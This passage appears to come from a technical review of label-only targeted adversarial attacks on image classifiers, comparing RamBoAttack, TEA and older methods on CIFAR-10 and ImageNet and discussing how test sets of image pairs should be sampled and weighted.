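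These results are also about untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. An image is at least as far from a particular target class as it is from the nearest wrong class. An image that is far from every boundary should therefore be hard with every target class, but an image close to one boundary can still be far from the target region.

In the ImageNet example of Vo and colleagues, RamBoAttack got the white stork classified as a "digital watch" at a distortion of 3.3, so the stork was close to at least one boundary. Yet it was a hard case for the older attacks when they started from a goldfish image. Its distance from the nearest boundary therefore can't explain the difficulty. RamBoAttack also found a goldfish example at a much lower distortion than the older attacks did, so those attacks had missed a closer image, even if the goldfish region was further away than the watch region.

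Fragmented regions may have opposite effects in untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack can use any wrong label, and an image surrounded by fragments of many classes has one close by in many directions. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class. Most of those fragments belong to other classes, and the scattered pieces of the target class could create additional local minima. An image that Zheng and colleagues call easy could therefore be a hard case for a targeted attack.

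They also ask why an attack with full access to the model can succeed on an image where an attack without it fails or needs far more queries. They compare the paths of two targeted attacks on easy, medium and hard images: PGD, which calculates the true gradient, and NES, which estimates it from scores. In their plots, PGD's path loops and crosses itself near the boundary, while NES's path is smooth. They conclude that PGD succeeds more easily because it calculates the direction exactly.

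This comparison is some evidence for the first explanation. If PGD succeeds within a limit on distortion and NES fails within the same limit, an adversarial example exists that NES missed. But NES uses the classifier's scores, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an attacker sees only labels. The shapes of the paths are weak evidence as well, because Zheng and colleagues compressed them into two dimensions with t-SNE. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances or directions, so a path that looks smooth on the plot may not be smooth in the original image space.

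### How much each explanation can account for

Both explanations can hold for the same pair of images. The final distortion is the distance to the nearest image in the target region, plus any excess the search failed to remove. Suppose the nearest dog-labelled image is 0.6 away from a car image and the attack stops at a distortion of 1.0, an excess of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, this is a hard case. It wouldn't be one if the search had removed all the excess, for a distortion of 0.6, or if the target region had been 0.3 away with the same excess, for a distortion of 0.7.

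On CIFAR-10, the counts from Vo and colleagues limit how many hard cases distance alone can explain. If the nearest image with the target label is at least 0.9 away, the pair is hard for every attack, including RamBoAttack, so there can't be more such pairs than RamBoAttack has hard cases.

At a threshold of 0.9, distance alone can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the hard cases for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. In the rest, the attacks missed closer images. The limit rises to about a fifth at 0.8 and half at 0.7. The true shares may be lower, because RamBoAttack may have missed closer images too. These figures apply only to the one network that Vo and colleagues tested.

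On ImageNet, target regions also seem to be typically much closer than the distance that defines a hard case. Chen and colleagues report a distance of 0.96 for targeted attacks with C&W, which has full access to the network, while Vo and colleagues call a pair hard when the distance is 15 or more. The comparison is rough because the C&W figure doesn't come from pairs where label-only attacks had failed, and those pairs could be unusually far apart.

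For small networks, researchers can calculate the true distance. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification, which can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. C&W's adversarial examples were often 6.6% to 13% further away than the nearest possible ones. If the same margin held for the CIFAR-10 network, a C&W result of 1.2 would mean the nearest target image was at least 1.06 away, and the pair would be hard for any attack at a threshold of 0.9. A C&W result of 0.4 would show that the label-only attack had missed a much closer image.

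C&W is a less reliable guide on networks with defences. One common defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. Vo and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. RamBoAttack did about as well as C&W when given 5,000 queries and better with 10,000 or more, so C&W had missed closer images despite having full access to the network.

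Adversarial training also increases the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. On the small MNIST networks in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, the increase averaged 423%. A better starting image or search method can't remove this increase, because it comes from the network itself.

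## Can a different search method solve the hard cases?

On CIFAR-10, one method did solve most of them: RamBoAttack, which Vo and colleagues designed for pairs on which older attacks stall.

The attack also tests the local-minimum explanation. It runs one of the older attacks until progress stops, then continues from the resulting image with a different kind of move. If the new moves get much closer to the source image, the older attack had missed a closer adversarial example.

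### Three stages and a switching rule

RamBoAttack first runs HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT from the starting image. When progress stalls, it switches to BlockDescent, which changes small squares of pixels. When BlockDescent stalls too, Sign-OPT refines the result. Vo and colleagues tested both options for the first step.

The attack detects a stall in the first stage by checking how far the distortion has fallen over a set number of queries. On CIFAR-10, it checks every 500 queries for HopSkipJump and every 400 for Sign-OPT, and switches to BlockDescent if the distortion has fallen by less than 0.01. For example, it would switch if HopSkipJump had only reduced the distortion from 1.400 to 1.395 in 500 queries. On ImageNet, the intervals are 2,000 queries for HopSkipJump and 1,000 for Sign-OPT, and the attack switches if the distortion has fallen by less than 1.

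The switch doesn't prove that the attack had reached a local minimum, because a run that is merely slow can trigger it too. From about its 25th step, after some 8,600 queries, HopSkipJump uses more than 500 queries for each gradient estimate, so on CIFAR-10 a single unlucky step is enough to trigger the switch.

BlockDescent's progress is more erratic, so the rule for leaving it uses an average. After $n$ queries in this stage, the attack calculates

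$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l=n-2T}^{n-T}\left(D_l - D_{l+T}\right),$$

where $D_l$ is the distortion after $l$ queries and $T$ is 500 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. This is roughly the average distortion over one window of $T$ queries minus the average over the next. BlockDescent stops when $\Delta$ falls below 0.01 on CIFAR-10 or 0.1 on ImageNet.

### How BlockDescent moves

BlockDescent repeats five steps:

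1. It picks a random position in one colour channel and takes the square of three by three values around it. On ImageNet it picks 16 squares at once.
2. It moves every value in the square by a fixed amount $\delta$ towards the corresponding value in the source image.
3. If the whole picture is no closer to the source image than before, it drops the change without a query.
4. Otherwise it queries the new picture. It keeps the change if the classifier still returns the target label and undoes it if not.
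5. After a full cycle, with as many squares as the picture has values, it divides $\delta$ by a constant $\lambda$, which is 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

The third step matters because a move can overshoot. If the values in a square differ from the source image by $d_1, \dots, d_k$, ignoring signs, the squared distance changes by

$$k\delta^2 - 2\delta\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i.$$

The picture gets closer only if the step $\delta$ is less than twice the average difference in the square. If that difference is 0.3, a step of 0.5 helps but a step of 0.7 doesn't.

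On CIFAR-10, $\delta$ starts at the largest difference anywhere in the picture, so BlockDescent at first queries only squares that still look very different from the source image. It gets to the other squares as $\delta$ shrinks, by half about every four cycles. On ImageNet, $\delta$ starts at the median difference and halves after every cycle.

### Why block moves can get past a stall

If noise has stopped the older attack, BlockDescent can continue because it doesn't estimate a direction. It queries only images that are closer to the source image than the current one, so a single target label guarantees progress.

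Vo and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network defended by region-based classification, which produces such noise by labelling many random points around a picture and returning the most common label. This blurs the boundary, so a binary search can't locate it exactly. RamBoAttack reached much lower distortions than all three older attacks, and Vo and colleagues say this is because BlockDescent doesn't need to find the boundary. Some of RamBoAttack's advantage on ordinary networks may also come from tolerating noise rather than from escaping local minima.

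A true local minimum is harder to leave. All nearby pictures that are closer to the source image have the wrong label, so BlockDescent has to reject every short move. It can escape only with a step long enough to land in another part of the target region. *SurFree* (2020) describes an attack that moves along one random direction at a time, and notes that such a search converges to a local minimum when the boundary is smooth and convex. Moving a few values at a time therefore does not guarantee reaching the best minimum.

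The two-valley example from the previous section shows how much step length matters. The source point was (1, −3), and the worse of the two runs ended at (0.17, −2.02), 1.28 away from it. In two dimensions, BlockDescent changes one coordinate at a time. To land in the better valley and still get closer to the source, it has to move the first coordinate by between 1.34 and 1.66.

| Move | New point | Distance from source | Label |
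|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate by 0.98 | (1.15, −2.02) | 0.99 | source class, so rejected |
| First coordinate by 1.5 | (1.67, −2.02) | 1.19 | target class |
| Then second coordinate by 0.75 | (1.67, −2.77) | 0.71 | target class |

Whether BlockDescent escapes depends on how far away the better valley is. The two moves in the lower rows nearly reach the better end point, at a distance of 0.69. But with the CIFAR-10 settings, the first step would be 0.98, the larger of the two differences, and every later step would be shorter, so BlockDescent would stay stuck. Vo and colleagues used a different source point in their version of the toy problem, where RamBoAttack reached the best point or came very close in all 100,000 runs.

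A test of $\lambda$ also suggests that short steps aren't essential. Vo and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 on 100 ImageNet pairs and found little difference, although 2 did best. With a value of 1, the step never shrinks. Longer steps may produce most of the improvement in this stage, before Sign-OPT refines the result.

### Results on all pairs and on the chosen sets

The exhaustive test on CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence. RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump at thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, a fifth as many at 0.8, and half as many at 0.7.

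The shrinking advantage shows that RamBoAttack removed most of the very bad results but left many mediocre ones. The older attacks can't have left more pairs above 0.9 than above 0.7, so at most a fifth of the pairs that RamBoAttack left above 0.7 were also above 0.9. On class-balanced CIFAR-10 sets, its median distortion was almost the same as that of the older attacks.

On the smaller sets, Vo and colleagues report the results mainly as curves and histograms:

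| Set | RamBoAttack compared with the older attacks |
|---|---|
| A (CIFAR-10, hard for the Boundary Attack) | lower distortion than the Boundary Attack on most pairs |
| B (CIFAR-10, hard for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump) | lower distortion than both on most pairs |
| C (CIFAR-10, non-hard) | about the same |
| D (CIFAR-10, hard for RamBoAttack) | lower mean and median distortion than all three |
| ImageNet, hard | lower distortion than Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, with fewer outliers |
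| ImageNet, non-hard | higher success rates, especially at 50,000 queries |

In the ImageNet example of the white stork and the goldfish, RamBoAttack reached a distortion of about 6.2 after 100,000 queries, compared with 11.8 for the best of the older attacks.

The timing of the gains suggests that BlockDescent caused them. With very small query budgets, RamBoAttack did about as well as the older attacks on the hard sets, but from about 11,000 queries it did clearly better. Vo and colleagues say that this is roughly when the attack switches from its first stage to BlockDescent.

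The version that starts with HopSkipJump later switches to Sign-OPT, and some of its improvement could come from that switch. The other version uses Sign-OPT both before and after BlockDescent, so a switch between the two methods can't explain its gains.

However, Vo and colleagues didn't test BlockDescent alone or replace it with something simpler. Jumping randomly away from the stalled image and then continuing with Sign-OPT might also have escaped some local minima, as might using the remaining queries to restart from another image of the target class. The results show that the older attacks missed closer images, but without these comparisons they don't show that small squares are the best way to find them.

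The result on set C fits the local-minimum explanation, since an escape method helps little when an attack isn't stuck. The untargeted tests on CIFAR-10, where RamBoAttack only matched Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, fit it too. The result on the ImageNet non-hard set fits less well, because RamBoAttack improved on pairs where the older attacks had already done fairly well. Ordinary refinement can still reduce a distortion of up to 7, so better convergence may explain the gains on that set.

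### Choosing pairs on which rivals failed

Sets A and B may make almost any attack look better than it is, even a second run of an older one, since some pairs were included only because of an unlucky run. Suppose two equally good attacks each have a three-in-four chance of ending at a distortion of 0.4 on every pair and a one-in-four chance of ending at 1.2, for an average of 0.6.

A researcher runs the old attack once on 100 pairs. It ends at 1.2 on about 25 of them, and these become the hard set:

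| Run on the 25 chosen pairs | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| Old attack, original run | 1.2 |
| New attack | 0.6 |
| Old attack, new random seeds | 0.6 |

Because of regression to the mean, the new attack seems to have halved the distortion, although it is no better than the old one.

Real pairs differ in difficulty, so the effect would be smaller than in this example. Vo and colleagues don't say whether they ran the older attacks on sets A and B with new random seeds or reused the runs that had placed the pairs in those sets. If they reused the runs, part of RamBoAttack's lead would be regression to the mean. New seeds would make the comparison of distortions fair for the chosen pairs, but the results still wouldn't show how the attacks compare on ordinary pairs.

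The effect can't explain the exhaustive counts, because every attack ran on all the pairs and nobody selected them by their results. So the tenfold difference at 0.9 is much better evidence than the curves for sets A and B.

Some recent work still identifies hard cases by a rival attack's failures. The untargeted attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* sometimes needed more queries on average than a rival attack, ADBA. The paper explains that its attack also succeeded on "hard samples" on which ADBA failed, and that these needed more queries. This is reasonable if the average includes only successful runs, since each extra success on a difficult image raises it. But to show that one attack solves another's hard cases, a paper should also count the images on which the rival succeeds and the new attack fails.

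### What set D adds

Set D instead contains 115 pairs on which RamBoAttack itself failed. Even on these pairs, RamBoAttack had lower mean and median distortions than the older attacks, and higher success rates at 25,000 and 50,000 queries. Its lead in success rate was clearest when the distortion threshold for success was somewhat above 1.0, particularly at 25,000 queries.

The results on set D are good evidence against the suspicion that every attack has its own hard pairs. If RamBoAttack had only replaced one set of failures with another, the older attacks should have done better on set D. Regression to the mean would also have favoured the older attacks if Vo and colleagues reused RamBoAttack's original runs.

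The averages don't show how often an older attack beat RamBoAttack on individual pairs. Suppose Sign-OPT found a much closer image on 20 of the 115 pairs and did worse on the other 95. Its mean and median distances could still be higher, but those 20 pairs would be cases in which RamBoAttack had got stuck. Comparing the attacks pair by pair would reveal these cases, as would taking the best result of the three older attacks on each pair.

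Set D probably also contains many pairs whose target region is far from the source image. No attack can end below 0.9 on such a pair, so a tie or a narrow win there is weak evidence of which attack escapes local minima. An attack with full access to the network could help identify these pairs, but Vo and colleagues ran theirs only on networks with defences.

They also don't say which of the two versions of RamBoAttack had to fail for a pair to enter the set. If only one version's failures determined the set, the other version would have had an easier test.

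### Does RamBoAttack keep the parts that matter?

Vo and colleagues' second explanation for its success is that it changes the picture one small area at a time. They reasoned that changing a small square would affect particular filters, because the filters in convolutional layers respond to local patterns. The older attacks change the whole picture at once. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on adversarial examples, explains that the way filters process images also motivated the square-shaped noise in Square Attack, an earlier method that uses the classifier's scores.

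Heat maps of the difference between the source image and the adversarial example show which regions RamBoAttack changed. Each pixel's value is the sum of its changes in the three colour channels, divided by the largest such sum in the picture. These maps were compared with the output of Grad-CAM, a tool that uses a network's gradients to mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a given label.

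Vo and colleagues' examples include a digital watch and a Staffordshire bull terrier as starting images. In these examples, RamBoAttack concentrated its changes in the regions of the starting image that Grad-CAM marked, while the other attacks spread their changes out more. RamBoAttack had no access to the Grad-CAM maps, so Vo and colleagues conclude that it found the important regions by itself.

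This is plausible because BlockDescent moves values towards the source image and keeps the change if the classifier still labels the image "digital watch". It therefore tends to remove whatever isn't needed for that label, and the parts of the watch that remain should be the ones the classifier relies on.

But the pictures are weak evidence. Vo and colleagues chose the examples and didn't measure the overlap, so we can't tell how often it occurs. The heat maps can also make the changes seem more concentrated than they are, because a single strongly changed pixel makes all the others look faint.

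Some overlap would also appear by chance, because photographers tend to put the main object near the middle. A fair test would calculate the overlap for every attack on all 120 ImageNet hard pairs, then repeat the calculation with Grad-CAM maps from unrelated pictures. If RamBoAttack's changes matched the right map much better than an unrelated one, and the older attacks' changes didn't, that would be good evidence for the claim.

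Even then, the overlap might result from success rather than cause it. Concentrating the change isn't an advantage in itself under the $l_2$ norm. Changing 100 values by 0.1 gives the same distortion as changing one value by 1.0, but ten times as much total change. To test whether location matters, a researcher could have BlockDescent change nine values scattered over the picture instead of a square of nine. If the scattered version solved just as many hard cases, filters and important regions would explain little of BlockDescent's success.

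### Using edges early in the search

RamBoAttack intervenes after an attack has stalled, while some newer methods try to make better use of the first few hundred queries. *GuidedRay* still describes finding the first direction as a major bottleneck in targeted attacks. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents the Targeted Edge-Informed Attack (TEA), which uses the edges in the starting image while the search is still far from the source image.

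The idea is that the outlines of an object do much to preserve its label, so an attack can change the smooth areas first. TEA finds the edges with a Sobel filter, which marks places where brightness changes sharply, and blurs the result into a mask $M$ that is near 1 on edges and near 0 elsewhere. It then repeatedly blends the current picture $x_k$ with the source image $x$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,(1 - M)\odot(x - x_k),$$

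where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\odot$ means that the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a pixel in a smooth area covers 20% of its remaining distance to the source image, while a pixel with a mask value of 0.9 covers only 2%.

When a step loses the target label, TEA starts changing patches of random size in areas that still differ strongly from the source image. The change fades out towards the border of each patch, so the patch doesn't create new edges. After 25 failures in a row, TEA switches to CGBA-H, the targeted version of Reza and colleagues' attack. On average, the switch happened after 554 to 602 queries, depending on the network.

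Like RamBoAttack's BlockDescent, TEA's patch stage moves small regions towards the source image and keeps only changes that preserve the label. RamBoAttack makes these moves after a gradient-based attack, while TEA makes them before one.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 randomly sampled ImageNet pairs. The table gives median distortions for ResNet-50. The results at 1,000 or more queries include the refinement with CGBA-H.

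| Queries | TEA | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| 500 | 46.8 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.1 | 52.1 |
| 2,500 | 29.7 | 33.2 |
| 5,000 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 15,000 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 20,000 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

TEA was 27% ahead at 500 queries, but it had no lead by 5,000. At 20,000 queries, the result depended on the network. On ViT, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, TEA had a median of 5.0, compared with 4.3 for the best other attack.

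The early results for ViT are less certain. In one table, the best of the other attacks has a median of 44.5 after 554 queries, but in another table, none of them has a median below 49.4 after 1,000. The median can't rise with more queries if every attack keeps its best image, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different set-up.

HopSkipJump's results are also surprisingly poor. Its median on ResNet-50 was still 79.6 after 20,000 queries, whereas Vo and colleagues found 10.87 after 25,000 queries on the same type of network. TEA's huge lead over HopSkipJump is therefore weak evidence of its strength, and its much smaller lead over the best other attack is the fairer measure.

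TEA's early lead doesn't mean that it solves hard cases. After 500 queries, its median distortion on ResNet-50 was three times Vo and colleagues' threshold of 15 for calling an ImageNet pair hard. After 20,000 queries, the median had fallen to 4.0, but it could be 4.0 whether none of the pairs or a fifth of them ended above 15.

Swaminathan and Akgün didn't test hard pairs separately or include RamBoAttack in the comparison. They note that CGBA-H doesn't explore again once it is trapped in a narrow region, so if the TEA stage ends in such a region, the run may stay there. Counting the pairs above 15 with and without the TEA stage would show whether TEA's early progress prevents these failures or only makes them happen sooner.

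## How should image pairs be sampled for a test set?

The share of hard pairs in a test set can decide which of two attacks looks better. Suppose an older attack has sorted all pairs into hard and non-hard, with nothing in between. New attack A succeeds on 95% of the non-hard pairs and 10% of the hard ones, and new attack B on 90% and 50%. If a share $h$ of the test set is hard, their overall success rates are

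$$A = 0.95 - 0.85h, \qquad B = 0.90 - 0.40h.$$

The two rates are equal when $0.45h = 0.05$, which is at a share of about 11%.

| Hard pairs in the test set | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| 11.1% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 70.0% |

A would lead by almost 3 points on a set with 5% hard pairs, but B would lead by 17.5 points on a set with equal numbers of hard and non-hard pairs.

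The best mix of hard and non-hard pairs depends on what the test is meant to measure. To estimate how often an attack succeeds on an arbitrary picture and target class, a researcher needs the two kinds in the same proportions as among all the pairs the dataset allows. Those proportions partly reflect how the dataset was built, since CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of birds and trucks, unlike people's photo collections. To find out whether a new search method gets past stalls, the researcher needs many hard pairs, however rare they are in the dataset.

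### Random targets and the next class in order

Vo and colleagues describe two common ways of choosing the target class on CIFAR-10. Some papers, including the one on Sign-OPT, pick a random target class for each source image. Others, including those on the Boundary Attack and OPT, use the next class in the dataset's numbering, $(y+1) \bmod 10$, where $y$ is the source class.

The next-class rule gives each source class exactly one target: aeroplane to car, car to bird, bird to cat, and so on, ending with truck to aeroplane. It covers only 10 of the 90 ordered class pairs, however many images the researcher uses. It leaves out car to dog, the class pair in Vo and colleagues' example of a hard case.

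Such a rule can shift the average success rate, as Wei and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show. Their attack succeeded about 26% of the time over all 90 pairs of digits. The average is 19% on the ten pairs that the next-digit rule would select, and it would have been 38% under a rule that adds 8 instead of 1. The shift may differ for label-only attacks.

Random targets don't have this bias, and a large set of them covers CIFAR-10's class pairs well. With 1,000 trials, each class pair gets 11 on average, and in most sets every pair would get between about 4 and 20. With 100 trials, about a third of the class pairs would get none.

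Vo and colleagues object that both schemes can produce an unbalanced set that lacks hard cases and so hides an attack's weaknesses. This objection is strong against the next-class rule at any sample size, but it applies mainly to small sets when targets are chosen at random on CIFAR-10.

A researcher can also use the classifier's scores to choose the target label. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues offers five options: a random label, the most likely label, the least likely, the median, or one that the user specifies. Their own targeted runs use the median label, which is halfway down the list when labels are ranked by the classifier's score for the source image, or about 500th of 1,000 on ImageNet.

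The median rule excludes the target classes to which the classifier assigns the highest and lowest probabilities. It should therefore make difficulty more even, though it may also exclude some hard cases. The target also depends on the network. The same cat picture might get the target "dalmatian" on one network and "goldfish" on another, so a comparison between networks would also change the target class. A comparison of several attacks on one network doesn't have this problem.

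### The balanced protocol

Vo and colleagues propose a protocol that fixes the number of images and targets for each source class:

1. Choose $N$ source classes at random.
2. Draw $n$ images at random from each of them.
3. For each source class, draw a group of $m$ different target classes. The same target class may appear in several groups.
4. Take a starting image for each target class from a pool of candidates.
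5. Attack every source image once towards each target class in its group.

This makes $N \times n \times m$ trials. On CIFAR-10, Vo and colleagues use all ten classes, ten images per class and all nine possible targets:

$$10 \times 10 \times 9 = 900.$$

Each of the 90 class pairs gets exactly ten trials, and the set is a hundredth of the size of the exhaustive test.

On ImageNet, they use 200 source classes, one image from each and five target classes per image:

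$$200 \times 1 \times 5 = 1{,}000.$$

There are $1{,}000 \times 999 = 999{,}000$ ordered class pairs, so the set covers about 0.1% of them.

The ImageNet set is balanced only in that each of its 200 source classes has the same number of targets. The other 800 classes never serve as a source, and the target classes come up unequally. If the five targets for each source class were chosen at random, about 370 of the 1,000 classes would never be a target, and others would appear several times. A thousand random images with one random target each would cover about as many class pairs and draw on about 630 source classes instead of 200.

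Each ImageNet class pair in the set also occurs only once, so the effect of the classes can't be separated from that of the particular images. No practical test set could repeat all 999,000 class pairs enough times, but a researcher could sort the classes into ten broad groups, such as birds, dogs and vehicles. With 1,000 trials, each of the 100 ordered combinations of groups, including each group paired with itself, could be tested ten times.

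### Equal counts and the share of hard cases

Balancing the classes doesn't raise the expected share of hard cases, because every class pair has the same weight in the CIFAR-10 balanced set as in the exhaustive test. If 5% of all image pairs are hard, a set of 900 should contain about 45 hard pairs. If only 1% are hard, it should contain about nine, but could easily contain four or fourteen by chance.

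Balancing also improves the precision of the overall success rate less than one might expect. Suppose 2% of the image pairs are hard in half of the class pairs and 18% in the other half, which is a large difference. The overall share is 10%, and the variance of a single random trial (hard or not hard) is

$$0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.0900.$$

In a balanced set, only the variation within class pairs remains:

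$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.18 \times 0.82}{2} = 0.0836.$$

Using equal class counts reduces the variance by 7%, so an estimate from 900 balanced trials is about as precise as one from 970 random trials. Most of the uncertainty comes from which pictures are in the set, and balancing the classes doesn't reduce that.

The balanced protocol is therefore most useful for ensuring that every CIFAR-10 class pair is included. Ten trials per class pair are too few to rank the class pairs by difficulty. If 5% of car-to-dog image pairs are hard, ten trials would include no hard pair about 60% of the time.

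### What four designs can estimate

| Design | What it estimates well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random images and targets | success rate in the natural mix | few hard pairs if they are rare |
| Balanced by class | success rate with all chosen source classes counted equally | few hard pairs, and few trials per class pair |
| Hard pairs only | success rate where an older attack failed | no information about ordinary pairs |
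| Stratified with weights | both of these success rates | needs the natural share of each group |

A test set with only hard pairs can show that attack B solves five times as many of them as attack A, but not that A does better on all the other pairs, or how much the hard pairs matter overall.

In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the pairs into groups and decides how many to draw from each. Hard pairs can then make up a third of the trials even if they are only 4% of the population. Weighting each group's result by its share of the population corrects the overall result for this oversampling.

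The hard and non-hard CIFAR-10 sets of Vo and colleagues aren't enough for such an estimate, because they leave out the pairs in between. A weighted estimate needs a third group that includes these pairs and any on which the older attacks disagree, such as one where Sign-OPT ends at 1.0 and HopSkipJump at 0.5. It also needs each group's natural share of all pairs, which Vo and colleagues don't give as numbers.

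### A weighted estimate, worked through

The shares can be estimated from a random sample instead of an exhaustive test. In this invented example, a researcher runs an older attack once on 2,500 random CIFAR-10 pairs and sorts them by final distortion. A hundred are hard, 250 fall in the middle and 2,150 are non-hard. The researcher keeps all the hard pairs, draws 100 at random from each of the other groups, and runs a new attack on these 300 pairs.

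| Group | Natural share | Trials | Successes | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4% | 100 | 40 | 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016 |
| Middle | 10% | 100 | 70 | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070 |
| Non-hard | 86% | 100 | 95 | 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.817 |

The estimated success rate in the natural mix is

$$0.016 + 0.070 + 0.817 = 0.903,$$

or about 90%. Without the weights, the same results give 205 successes in 300 trials, or 68%.

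If $w_g$ is the natural share of group $g$, $p_g$ the success rate there and $n_g$ the number of trials, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_g \frac{w_g^2\, p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}} \approx 0.019.$$

For 300 purely random trials, the standard error of the overall rate would be 0.017. The stratified set is slightly less precise about the overall rate because only 100 of its trials come from the group that makes up 86% of the population. But it has 100 hard pairs, where a random set would have about 12, and this cuts the standard error for the hard group from 14 percentage points to 5. With 50 hard, 50 middle and 200 non-hard trials, the standard error of the overall rate would be 0.015, which is better than that of the random set.

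The overall rate from a weighted estimate also stays unbiased when some pairs are labeled hard only because of one unlucky run, as long as every attack in the comparison, including the older one, is run afresh on the chosen pairs. The wrong labels only shrink the measured difference between the hard and non-hard groups.

For a new network, the researcher would have to estimate the shares again by running the older attack on a random sample of pairs. With 2,500 pairs and 50,000 queries each, that takes up to 125 million queries, which is less than 3% of the number needed for the exhaustive test of one attack.

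### How many trials does a rare hard pair need?

If a share $p$ of all pairs is hard, the chance that $n$ independent random trials include at least one hard pair is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be about $3/p$. Estimating $p$ takes many more trials, because the sample needs about 25 hard pairs to bring the standard error down to a fifth of $p$.

| Share of hard pairs | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one | Trials to expect 25 |
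|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25,000 |

Small test sets can miss rare failures. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* computes its success rates from 200 images, following an earlier paper. Its untargeted attack and two rivals all reach 100% on a ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries. With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), so the test can't show which of the three attacks fails least often at that budget. The differences are much clearer at small budgets. With 50 queries, the new attack succeeds on 55% of the images and the better of those two rivals on 22.5%.

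### Trials that share an image

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but many trials in the balanced sets share an image. The 900 CIFAR-10 trials use only 100 source images, each paired with nine targets. If one car image lies unusually far from every boundary, it can produce nine hard cases.

For groups of $k$ trials that share an image, the variance of the average grows by the factor

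$$1 + (k-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same group. With $k = 9$ and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.6, so the 900 trials are worth about 350 independent ones. On ImageNet, each source image occurs five times. With the same correlation, the 1,000 trials would be worth about 560.

Shared starting images could matter more. If every CIFAR-10 trial with "dog" as the target started from the same dog picture, and likewise for the other classes, each picture would affect 90 of the 900 trials. A correlation of 0.1 between trials that share a picture would then give a factor of 9.9 and reduce the set to the equivalent of about 90 independent trials. Vo and colleagues don't make clear how often they reused a starting image, so the loss might be anywhere from almost nothing to this much.

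Trials that share a class are less of a problem on CIFAR-10, because the test set includes all ten classes. On ImageNet, the 200 source classes are a sample, and an unusual class affects all five of its trials. A different sample of 200 classes could therefore change the result more than one would expect from the number of trials.

A researcher can avoid most of this sharing without using more queries. CIFAR-10 has enough images for 900 different source images, 90 from each class and ten for each class pair, with a different starting image for every trial. This design can't compare several targets on the same source image, so the crossed design described earlier is better for that. If a test set already shares images, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling source images together with all their trials, and doing the same for starting images.

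### What recent papers do

Two papers on targeted attacks, from 2025 and 2026, use random samples. For each of its three datasets, *GuidedRay* takes 1,000 random images that the classifier labels correctly, assigns each a random target class and runs one trial per image. By default, each trial has one starting image, and all attacks that need a starting image use the same one. Swaminathan and Akgün sample 1,000 pairs of correctly classified ImageNet images from different classes. They don't mention balancing the sample by class.

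| Work | Size of test set | Choice of target class |
|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | 900 trials (CIFAR-10), 1,000 (ImageNet) | all nine others (CIFAR-10), five at random (ImageNet) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 images (CIFAR-10), 1,000 (ImageNet) | median label |
| Swaminathan and Akgün | 1,000 image pairs (ImageNet) | class of the second picture |
| *GuidedRay* | 1,000 images per dataset | random |

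Sharing the starting image between attacks, as *GuidedRay* does, is good practice because a favorable starting image then helps all of them. Using each source image only once also avoids losing information to repeated images. However, *GuidedRay* has about 11 trials per class pair on CIFAR-10, but covers only about a tenth of the 9,900 class pairs on CIFAR-100 and about a thousandth of those on ImageNet.

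Zheng and colleagues tested whether 1,000 images are enough to rank attacks. They drew five random ImageNet subsets, each with one image from every class, and found that the averages varied little and the ranking stayed the same. Results for single images varied widely, even within a class.

Stable averages are expected, because the standard error of a success rate over 1,000 independent trials can't exceed 1.6 points, whatever share of the images is hard. Zheng and colleagues built all five subsets in the same way, so a bias in the design would have appeared in all of them, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Their test supports using 1,000 random images to compare averages when the attacks are more than a few points apart, but it provides little evidence about rare hard cases.

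*GuidedRay* drew new samples for its main tests instead of using the sets that Vo and colleagues built, and so did Swaminathan and Akgün. This is understandable for the CIFAR-10 hard sets, since *GuidedRay* attacks a different network. A balanced set is easier to reuse because it contains no difficulty labels. A researcher can use it with any network after replacing misclassified source and starting images with others of the same class.

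Hard pairs become rarer as the query budget grows. With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump failed in 48% of the CIFAR-10 trials and 64% of the ImageNet trials in *GuidedRay*, under that paper's distortion limits. At such a budget, 1,000 random trials contain hundreds of failures, and the researcher can sort the trials by HopSkipJump's results without extra queries. Oversampling hard pairs becomes worthwhile at budgets like 50,000 queries, where an attack may fail on only a few pairs in a hundred.

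## Which scores and rules give a fair ranking of attacks?

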